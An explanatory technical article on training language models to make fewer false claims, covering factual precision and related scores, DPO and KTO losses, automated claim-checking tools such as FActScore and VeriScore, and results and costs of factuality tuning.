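# Training language models to be factual with preference optimization

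## Background: false claims in long responses and training on preferences

Factuality tuning trains a large language model to make fewer false statements. The trainer samples several responses to one prompt, estimates how much of each is true, and adjusts the model to make the truer responses more probable relative to the others. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) described the basic method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* and reported large cuts in error. Researchers dispute how well such gains hold up. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five later methods and found almost no significant improvement over the model without factuality tuning on a shared benchmark.

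The target of all this work is hallucination, the field's name for fluent, plausible text that is false or has nothing behind it.

### One biography, several claims

Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short biography of the musician Yo-Yo Ma. It describes him as a flutist who was born in Paris in 1951, performed at the Sydney Opera House, and made bestselling albums alongside the "renowned violinist, Lang Lang". Ma was born in Paris, but in 1955. He is a cellist, and Lang Lang is a pianist.

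Strictly speaking, the biography of Ma is wrong, but a page with thirty correct statements and one bad date would get the same mark. A training procedure that marks both texts alike can't favour the better one. Marking each sentence separately helps less than one might expect, because a single sentence can mix true and false claims. The opening sentence about Ma, for example, gives a true birthplace, a false year and a false instrument. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported material.

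The usual unit is therefore smaller than a sentence. A claim (also "atomic claim" or "atomic fact") is a short statement that carries one checkable piece of information, such as "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris". A claim is supported if the evidence consulted backs it up. Min and colleagues tie support to a particular source, Wikipedia in their study, because sources can conflict and because readers care about agreement with a source they trust. An unsupported claim may therefore be false or merely unverified. For example, a checker who finds no mention of an album by Ma and Lang Lang will mark the claim that they made one as unsupported, even though the album may exist.

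Factual precision is the share of a response's claims that have support:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims extracted from the response. The Ma biography can be split into six claims (birth year, birthplace, his instrument, the Sydney performances, Lang Lang's instrument, the joint albums). If the evidence supports only the birthplace and the performances, precision is 2/6, or 0.33. Correcting "flutist" to "cellist" raises it to 0.5, but a single right-or-wrong mark for the whole response would not change. Min and colleagues give a starker example, in which two responses with precisions of 66.7% and 10.0% both score zero under a rule that every piece of information must have support.

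The measure assumes that whether the source supports a claim is not debatable, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim has equal weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. It also ignores how much a response covers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a response of one correct fact and a response of fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, although the second is far harder to produce. Scores such as F1@K add a term for coverage.

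Results from 2023 explain why researchers took up the problem, though they are now dated. Min and colleagues had human annotators check biographies against Wikipedia and found precision of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine. The average response contained between 26 and 41 claims. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer, and for all three systems the later parts of a biography were less accurate than the beginning. One reason is that errors lead to further errors. Another is probably that biographies open with widely repeated facts such as nationality.

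Current systems do much better on well-documented topics. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, even without web access. On their own benchmark of multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research papers and code, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. In the three domains other than code, even a correct claim fails if the citation attached to it does not support it. The older pattern also persists, as *IUQ* (2026) reports less faithful claims, and more mixing of faithful with fabricated ones, in biographies of lesser-known people than in answers on popular topics. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have not solved the problem. Chen and colleagues measured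 hallucination rates for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B that were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher than those of comparable models without such reasoning.

### Why imitation leaves falsehoods in place

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict a very large body of text. The objective is maximum likelihood. The loss on each passage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and training lowers the average loss. Tian and colleagues argue that this objective does not always favour true answers.

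Their example is the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" One model almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" and is therefore almost always correct. A second model spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica. If the corpus answers the question in other words, such as "Ma was born in Paris", the first model might give that sentence a probability of one in a million, for a loss of 13.8 (using natural logarithms), while the second gives it one in a hundred, for a loss of 4.6. With these invented numbers, the second model has a much lower loss even though it often names the wrong city.

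The first model has a higher loss because of its phrasing, not its geography. A third model that spread its probability over fifty ways of saying "Paris", and nothing else, would have a loss of 3.9 and beat both. Likelihood training therefore favours truth when the corpus is accurate and the model fits it well enough. More generally, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would make no errors if it exactly matched an error-free training distribution, but that it would need a prohibitive amount of data to do so. Tian and colleagues say that the objective only "may" reward spreading probability onto false answers, and that false statements follow when a model underfits its data or meets a question that the data do not answer.

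How often this happens depends on the fact. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday, but their theory gives a lower bound on the error rate for facts that the corpus hardly mentions. They compare generating valid text with judging whether a given text is valid, and prove that a model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice its error rate at judging validity. Two correction terms lower this bound, but both are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. Birthdays are a simple example because no pattern links a name to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the corpus contains no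 mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in a simpler setting. Hallucination is not inevitable after further training, however. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly.

The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to $y$ after $x$. The SFT loss on one example is

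$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses the pretraining objective on better-chosen text. Its loss raises the probability of the example response and has no term for responses to avoid. Other responses lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one, so the loss does not distinguish a false answer from a true answer worded differently. Imitation also causes problems when the examples are unreliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers.

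### From a ranking to a loss

Preference training replaces the single example with a preference pair, two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Call them $y_w$ and $y_l$, for winner and loser. To turn such marks into something a computer can optimise, most methods borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

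$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability is about 0.73.

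The established way to train on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model to human preferences, then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. If the second step is unconstrained, the language model drifts into odd text that exploits quirks of the reward model. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model normally taken just after SFT. A positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

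Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. Their starting point is a known result about the penalised objective. Its best possible solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities for a given prompt sum to one. Solved for the reward, this reads

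$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is that best solution and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the factor cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from the two models' probabilities. Its building block is the log-ratio of a response, which compares the model in training with the reference model:

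$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss on one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this quantity over all pairs. A log-ratio is positive if the model being trained gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ acts as the response's implied reward.

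A worked example makes the sizes concrete. Take $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen response and one of −3 for the rejected response. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model ($e^2$), and the rejected one has shrunk to about a twentieth of its former probability ($e^{-3}$). The margin inside the brackets is

$$0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$$

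The implied probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shifts would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08. A larger $\beta$ therefore brings the loss close to zero after a smaller departure from the reference model.

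A training step on this loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues show that the loss weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma$ of the negative of the margin. This value is 0.38 in the example, 0.5 at the start of training, and close to 1 for a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin. They found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

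Unlike imitation, DPO also lowers the probability of the worse response. Suppose that a model, asked about Ma, sometimes produces the biography with the flute and sometimes the one with the cello. SFT can train the model to copy the cello biography. DPO can also make the flute biography less likely, and because the model wrote both texts, the training targets errors that it actually makes. The ranking doesn't have to come from a human, since any procedure that puts the truer response first will work.

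The ranking conveys limited information. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47 as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen response has become less probable than it was. The loss also applies to whole responses. If the rejected biography has the birthplace right, training lowers the probability of that true claim along with the false one about the flute, so some researchers have tried sentence-level losses. The most important limit is that if the label is wrong, DPO will train the model towards the falsehood just as readily.

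### Labels without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is related to DPO but needs only a good or bad label on each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO, this point is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training rewards good responses for having log-ratios above the point and bad responses for having log-ratios below it. A set of $n$ preference pairs becomes $2n$ separate examples, and good and bad examples need not be equally common, an advantage that *MR-Align* (2025), a factuality method for reasoning models, also notes. In tests of general response quality on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO as good as DPO or better. Examples whose log-ratios are very far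 from the reference point have almost no effect on training, which gives some protection against wrong labels but can also prevent the model from learning hard cases. For factuality, the label can come from a cut-off on a score. FactAlign, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, labels a response good if its score exceeds the model's own average.

### The five steps of factuality tuning

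Labels from people are expensive here. Tian and colleagues cite about nine minutes of a professional fact-checker's time for one biography, so they automated the whole procedure:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model.
2. Split each response into claims, a job they gave to GPT-3.5.
3. Score each response by the average estimated truth of its claims, judged either against retrieved evidence or by the model's own confidence.
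4. Pair up the responses to each prompt, with the higher score as chosen and the lower as rejected, and drop ties. Ten biographies of one person yield up to 45 pairs.
5. Train, with SFT on the sampled responses first and then DPO on the pairs.

The scoring happens only during training, so the trained model answers without extracting claims or looking anything up.

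## What makes one response more factual than another

Factuality tuning marks the response with the higher score as chosen, so the scoring formula determines what the model learns. Tian and colleagues used factual precision. Other researchers have used the same counts in different formulas, which can rank the same responses in opposite orders.

A request for a biography might get three responses. Response A makes 3 claims, all supported by the evidence. Response B makes 20 claims, of which 16 are supported, and Response C makes 40, of which 24 are supported. As before, $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total, so $U = T - S$ is the number of unsupported claims.

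| Score | A (3 of 3) | B (16 of 20) | C (24 of 40) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, $S/T$ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| Detail level, $S$ | 3 | 16 | 24 | C, B, A |
| F1@20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.75 | B, C, A |
| $S - U$ | 3 | 12 | 8 | B, C, A |
| $S - 0.6T$ | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | B, A, C |
| $S/(1+T)$ | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.59 | B, A, C |
| $S/(1+T) + 0.1\log(1+S)$ | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.91 | B, C, A |

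B ranks first on most rows, but the order of A and C varies between rows, which matters because preference training compares responses in pairs. A trainer who ranks by precision marks A as chosen and C as rejected. Ranking by F1@20 instead reverses these labels, so DPO pushes the model in the opposite direction.

### What each score encourages

A simple test is to ask when adding a claim would raise the score. Suppose the added claim has probability $p$ of being supported.

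Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported changes expected precision from $S/T$ to $(S+p)/(T+1)$, which is an increase only if $p$ is greater than the current precision. Response A already has perfect precision, so another claim could lower it but not raise it. A model trained on this ranking therefore does best to state only the few claims most likely to be supported. When precision is low, much less certain claims can raise it. Amatya and colleagues measured a precision of 0.35 for an untrained Llama model's biographies, so adding a claim with a 40% chance of support would raise the expected precision.

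Detail level is the number of supported claims. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from length, because a model can also lengthen a response with hallucinations. Ranking by detail level alone would encourage a model to keep guessing, since unsupported claims don't lower the count.

F1@K combines precision with a measure of coverage. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, took the formula over from SAFE, an earlier metric that also checks claims against web search:

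$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

A response with no supported claims scores zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so A scores only 0.26 despite perfect precision, because its recall is 3/20. When $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$. While a response has fewer than $K$ supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported, $p$, exceeds $S/(T+K)$. This threshold is half the current score, so it never exceeds 0.5. For A, a claim with a 14% chance of being supported would raise the expected score. Once a response has $K$ supported claims, recall cannot increase and only precision matters, so C gains only from claims with a chance above about 60%. The model therefore learns to reach $K$ supported claims, by guessing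 if necessary, and to be more careful about adding claims after that.

The scores therefore depend heavily on $K$. Song and colleagues set it separately for each kind of task, at the median number of claims in the responses of all the models under comparison. They found about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.9 in its answers to ordinary chatbot prompts. But the median also depends on which models are in the pool, and a small change in $K$ can reverse a ranking. Response B beats C by 0.76 to 0.75 with $K = 22$, but loses by 0.74 to 0.75 with $K = 23$. Amatya and colleagues used $K = 20$ for biographies, and adding one more training run to their pool would have moved the median to 23. Across all the pools they tried, $K$ ranged from 5 to 29, and the untrained model's score for identical responses fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Chen and colleagues call the constant "semi-arbitrary"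 and report detail level instead. FactAlign uses $K = 100$, which would put C first by 0.34 to 0.27.

Subtracting unsupported claims from supported ones gives a steadier rule. Under $S - U$, a claim is worth adding if it is more likely than not to have support, whatever the response already contains. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a close relative, a fixed charge $\epsilon$ for every claim:

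$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} (z_i - \epsilon) = S - \epsilon T$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.6, so a correct claim adds 0.4 to the score and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6. Stating a claim therefore raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being correct. Response C scores zero, because its 24 supported claims add 9.6 and its 16 unsupported claims subtract 9.6. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the ranking is the same as under $S - U$.

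Chen and colleagues add three terms together:

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

$J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. It also slightly favours longer responses, as Amatya and colleagues point out, because $S/(1+T)$ equals precision multiplied by $T/(1+T)$. An error-free response scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.75 with three and 0.95 with nineteen. This effect is just large enough to give B a higher score than A.

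Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less to the score than the one before. The first adds $0.69\lambda$ and the twenty-first adds $0.05\lambda$. Chen and colleagues tried values of 0.01 and 0.1 for $\lambda$. At 0.01 the order stays B, A, C, and at 0.1 C overtakes A. With $\mu$ at 0.1, the judge's verdict can change the order when scores are close. If $\lambda$ is zero and the judge approves of A but not of B, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.76. The combined score pushes a model towards answers that are fairly detailed, mostly accurate and approved by the judge, and the two weights control the balance.

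### Is a false claim worse than a missing one?

The argument for ranking responses by precision alone is that false claims are worse than omissions, because readers who notice a gap can look elsewhere but have no reason to check a fluent falsehood. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument in *Only Say What You Know* to justify a cut-off. They score each step of a model's reasoning by the share of its claims that are supported, label the steps below a threshold unreliable, and have GPT-5 remove or soften whatever the answer took from them. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. Because 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original answer and reasoning, the improvement required almost no new information.

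Weighting supported and unsupported claims differently doesn't quite lead to precision, though. If an unsupported claim does $w$ times as much harm as a supported claim does good, the natural score is $S - wU$. A claim is then worth stating if its probability $p$ of being supported exceeds $w/(1+w)$, which is 50% for $w = 1$ and 90% for $w = 9$. Liu and Wang's penalty of 0.6 corresponds to $w = 1.5$. With precision, the threshold varies by response and is lowest for the responses with the most errors.

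Which of the three responses is best depends on $w$. C is best if $w$ is below 0.67, B is best between 0.67 and 3.25, and A is best above that. Preferring A means holding that one unsupported claim outweighs more than three supported ones, which is plausible for drug doses but hard to defend for an actor's film credits. Few unsupported claims have been shown to be false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results contradicted only 9 and left 135 unsettled. A large $w$ therefore mostly penalises unsettled claims.

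The case against precision is that it rewards saying less, since a response can leave out hard material without lowering its score. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate about her parents and her exclusion from the succession but omits how she got back into the line and became queen. They recommend reporting precision alongside the refusal rate and the average number of claims. That works for a table of results, but a ranking needs a single number, so whoever trains the model has to decide how heavily to penalize omissions. A fixed penalty per claim seems the better starting point because it makes that decision explicit.

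### Hard cases

A one-sentence answer with one true claim scores 1.0 on precision, 0.5 on $S/(1+T)$ and 0.10 on F1@20. FAITH, another method that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers were one sentence long and averaged 0.4 supported claims. Its F1@20 was about 0.04. F1@K and $S - U$ both rank such short biographies low, as they should. But if the question was where Yo-Yo Ma was born, one claim is a complete answer, and precision gives a better ranking than F1@20, which rewards adding nineteen more claims.

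A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is 0/0 and researchers have to pick a convention. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average. Amatya and colleagues give zero to any response without claims, and for FAITH's answers to general instructions this choice alone lowers precision from 0.78 to 0.10. F1@K is also zero for a refusal. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a version of Qwen3-8B with abstention training averaged 30.2 on F1@K, against 65.6 for the original model. A response with forty claims, all unsupported, gets zero as well. F1@K, detail level and $S/(1+T)$ all score an honest refusal no higher than such a response. $S - U$ gives the refusal 0 and the unsupported response −40, and it still scores a mostly accurate answer above both.

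Filler, meaning claims that are true but irrelevant, can inflate any score that only counts support. If we add seventeen correct statements about the history of the cello to response A, it has 20 of 20 claims supported and comes first on every row of the table except detail level. A model trained by Amatya and colleagues did something similar when asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said it knew nothing about him, then described what garden designers do, and received an $S/(1+T)$ of 0.93.

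The relevance term in Chen and colleagues' formula is too small to correct this. If $\lambda$ is zero, Response B scores only 0.86 with the judge's approval. Liu and Wang instead make relevance a condition, so a response that fails it receives −1 regardless of its counts. In Min and colleagues' study, human annotators gave irrelevant claims their own label. The published precision figures include these claims in $T$ but not in $S$, so filler lowers the score.

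Vague claims that cannot be wrong are harder to exclude, because they are on topic. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, observe that a biography of Joe Biden could earn perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. All the counting scores reward this, and Song and colleagues' rule of extracting only verifiable claims doesn't stop it, since the statement is verifiable. The remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose comes before the counting. They list statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and weight each claim by how surprising it remains once one assumes them:

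$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{the obvious statements})$$

A claim that follows from the list has a weight near zero, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. An optimiser then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as large as possible. Precision is computed on the selected claims.

How much such filtering matters depends on the text. *DnDScore* (2024), a study of methods for splitting text into claims, filtered out duplicates and found that precision changed by at most two percent in all settings but one, where it fell by almost four. Ordinary responses apparently contain little padding that distorts the score. But training on the score rewards padding, so filtering may matter more there.

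Repeating a wrong claim distorts the score in the other direction. Suppose three of B's four unsupported claims are that Ma is a flutist, that he plays the flute, and that he is a flute player. Counting this error once would raise B's precision from 0.80 to 0.89 and its $S - U$ from 12 to 14. Only detail level is unaffected, because it ignores errors. Jiang and colleagues' filter keeps one of the three claims, since each implies the others. The filter cannot catch a claim that depends on an earlier error without repeating it. Min and colleagues' annotators found such a claim in a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia, which said she had appeared in a programme, though Wikipedia did not confirm this. They marked the appearance as unsupported and the next claim, that the programme was a TV show, as irrelevant. Both claims stay in the total, so one error lowers precision twice.

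No score in the table can separate a trivial error from a dangerous one. If one of ten claims in a medical answer is wrong, precision is 0.9 whether the error is the year of a drug's approval or a dose ten times too high. A weighted precision, $\sum w_i z_i / \sum w_i$, would distinguish the two errors. With a weight of 10 for the dose and 1 for every other claim, the score is 0.95 if the year is wrong and 0.47 if the dose is wrong. But someone has to supply those weights, and Jiang and colleagues' measure of surprise is no substitute, because an approval year can be as hard to guess as a dose. A judge model might penalize the wrong dose, but with $\mu$ at 0.1 its verdict changes the total by only a tenth of a point.

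## Labelling responses by checking claims against retrieved evidence

Whichever formula a trainer picks, something has to count the claims in every sampled response and decide which of them have support. Min and colleagues paid human annotators about $4 per biography, so checking the 6,500 biographies that they wanted to compare would have cost $26,000. They wrote a program called FActScore instead, and later programs follow its outline:

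1. A language model extracts the claims from the response.
2. A search over Wikipedia or the web retrieves text that bears on each claim.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, compares the claim with that text and accepts or rejects it.
4. The share of claims accepted is the response's precision.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore's verifier is a language model prompted with passages from Wikipedia, then the claim, then "True or False?" The claim counts as supported if the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False". Without the passages, a Llama verifier with 7 billion parameters ranked PerplexityAI last of three systems, although human annotators had found it the most accurate. With the passages, the verifier estimated PerplexityAI's precision almost exactly but accepted too many of the other two systems' claims. It estimated ChatGPT's precision at 75%, compared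 with the annotators' figure of 58%, and so wrongly ranked ChatGPT first.

Min and colleagues therefore added a lookup test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well a model with access to a text collection predicts it. When they accepted only the claims that passed both tests, the estimate for ChatGPT was off by no more than half a point. The estimate for PerplexityAI was now 10 points too low, but the estimates ranked the three systems correctly.

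FActScore's reported error rate of under 2% is the error in a model's average precision, measured with whichever variant was most accurate for that model. Preference training compares single responses, and a verifier can get the average right while ranking them badly. For example, labelling claims by coin toss would put InstructGPT's precision at about 50%, within 7.5 points of the true 42.5%, but it could not distinguish a good biography from a bad one. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more accurate on individual claims than the Llama verifier, even where the Llama verifier with the lookup test gave more accurate averages. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting false claims, which inflated its averages, whereas the Llama verifier's mistakes went both ways and cancelled out. The verifier that is more accurate on single claims is probably the better choice for ranking responses.

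Wikipedia suits biographies because most well-known people have an article, so the program can easily find the relevant page. Other subjects need a wider search. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) uses Google Search and adds two steps after extracting claims. A revision step replaces vague references, so "He has performed at the Sydney Opera House" would become "Yo-Yo Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House." The pronoun matters little when the verifier already has Ma's article, but a web search needs his name. A relevance check then drops claims that are not worth checking.

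Song and colleagues object that SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, and so extracts opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". It also splits sentences too finely. From one sentence about Longwood House, it extracted four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. SAFE's relevance check discards some verifiable claims, and the two steps it adds took 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4.

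VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor processes the response one sentence at a time, using up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence to resolve pronouns. Advice, opinions and fiction yield no claims. Each claim is then used as a search query, and the verifier checks it against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and none contradicts it.

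| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Everything | Everything | Verifiable events and states |
| Vague references | Left in place | Separate revision step | Resolved during extraction |
| Filter | None | Relevance check | Built into extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Final score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

When three raters chose between lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. But to save time and money, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove unwanted claims, so the margin probably exaggerates VeriScore's advantage. VeriScore is still in use. Luo and colleagues ran it in 2026 with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and Amatya and colleagues used it for their shared benchmark. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore,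 keeps the original design of extracting claims and then validating each one.

### FactTune-FS

Tian and colleagues trained one version of their model, FactTune-FS, on labels from FActScore, and another, FactTune-MC, on labels from the model's own confidence. They chose 355 well-known people (296 for training and 59 for testing) and 200 medical conditions (150 for training and 50 for testing), all with the Wikipedia articles that FActScore needs. Llama-1-7B wrote ten biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions about every condition, such as the common symptoms of a stroke. The training set therefore contained 2,960 biographies and 5,400 medical answers, enough for at most 13,320 and 13,500 preference pairs, respectively, before ties were dropped.

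A small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking compared the extracted claims with the article. Tian and colleagues then used the same procedure to evaluate the trained models on the test subjects. For medical answers, a correct claim also had to be relevant to the question to be counted. The counts below are averages per response.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
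|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.78 | 12.16 | 0.568 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 0.630 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.81 | 3.75 | 0.812 | 10.88 | 4.50 | 0.707 |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 0.701 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 0.635 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 0.895 | 12.53 | 3.47 | 0.783 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 0.748 | 9.63 | 5.50 | 0.636 |
| Llama-2-Chat, FactTune-FS | 19.94 | 4.06 | 0.831 | 9.38 | 5.25 | 0.682 |

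In all four comparisons with the SFT model, the number of correct claims rose while the number of incorrect ones fell, so the models didn't improve their precision just by saying less. None of the rival methods in the study achieved both. One of them, DoLa, changes how the model picks each word by contrasting its layers. Combining it with FactTune-FS raised the share of correct claims in three of four cases.

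The best-known result of the study is a cut in error rate of 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions. It compares FactTune-FS on Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, the conversational version that Meta trained with RLHF. The error rate is one minus the share correct:

$$\frac{0.252 - 0.105}{0.252} \approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{0.364 - 0.217}{0.364} \approx 0.40$$

Llama-2-Chat and FactTune-FS share a base model but were trained differently. Llama-2-Chat has to handle any request, while FactTune-FS was trained on the kind of prompt used in the test. That can't explain the whole gap, since the SFT model was also trained on such prompts and was no more accurate than Llama-2-Chat. Relative to the SFT model, FactTune-FS reduces the error rate by 65% and 41%. But the comparison is little guide to how much a developer with a working chat model would gain from the method.

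Tian and colleagues tested this directly by tuning Llama-2-Chat itself. Its error rate fell 33% on biographies, from 0.252 to 0.169, and 13% on medical questions, from 0.364 to 0.318. The 13% is doubtful, because the published counts of 9.38 correct and 5.25 incorrect claims give a correct share of 0.641, not the reported 0.682. With that share, the cut would be about 1%. The other medical rows in the table match their counts, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.

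Because FActScore both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, the models might have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more factual. To test this, Tian and colleagues gave human evaluators the Llama-1 models' responses and the relevant Wikipedia articles, and asked them to count the facts and the errors. By this count, accuracy rose from 0.582 to 0.846 on biographies and from 0.662 to 0.838 on medical answers. This confirms the improvement, though FActScore exaggerated it somewhat. On biographies, errors fell by 63% by the human count and by 76% according to FActScore. However, the evaluators relied on Wikipedia, as FActScore does, so they tested how well it verifies claims against that evidence but not whether the evidence was well chosen.

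The tuned models also wrote simpler, less casual sentences, and some of their biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. All of these results come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

### The cost of checking

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *VERIFASTSCORE* that, for an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifier. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds. Sampling ten responses to each of 4,000 prompts produces 40,000 responses, which would take about 46 days to score one at a time.

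Running many checks at once saves time but doesn't reduce the cost. The searches cost about 1.7 cents per response, or $690 for all 40,000 responses. Using commercial models to extract and verify the claims costs much more. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 responses this way, which would come to about $104,000 for 40,000. They avoided this cost by fine-tuning small open models for both tasks.

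Rajendhran and colleagues built VeriFastScore, which extracts and verifies claims in a single model call. It uses each sentence of the response as a search query and pools the snippets, which come to about 4,000 tokens. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes the response and the snippets together and outputs a list of claims, each marked as supported or unsupported. They trained the model to reproduce VeriScore's output on about 9,000 responses. They report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, although their average times of 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 seconds for VeriFastScore imply a factor of 4.5. At 23 seconds each, the 40,000 responses would take about 11 days.

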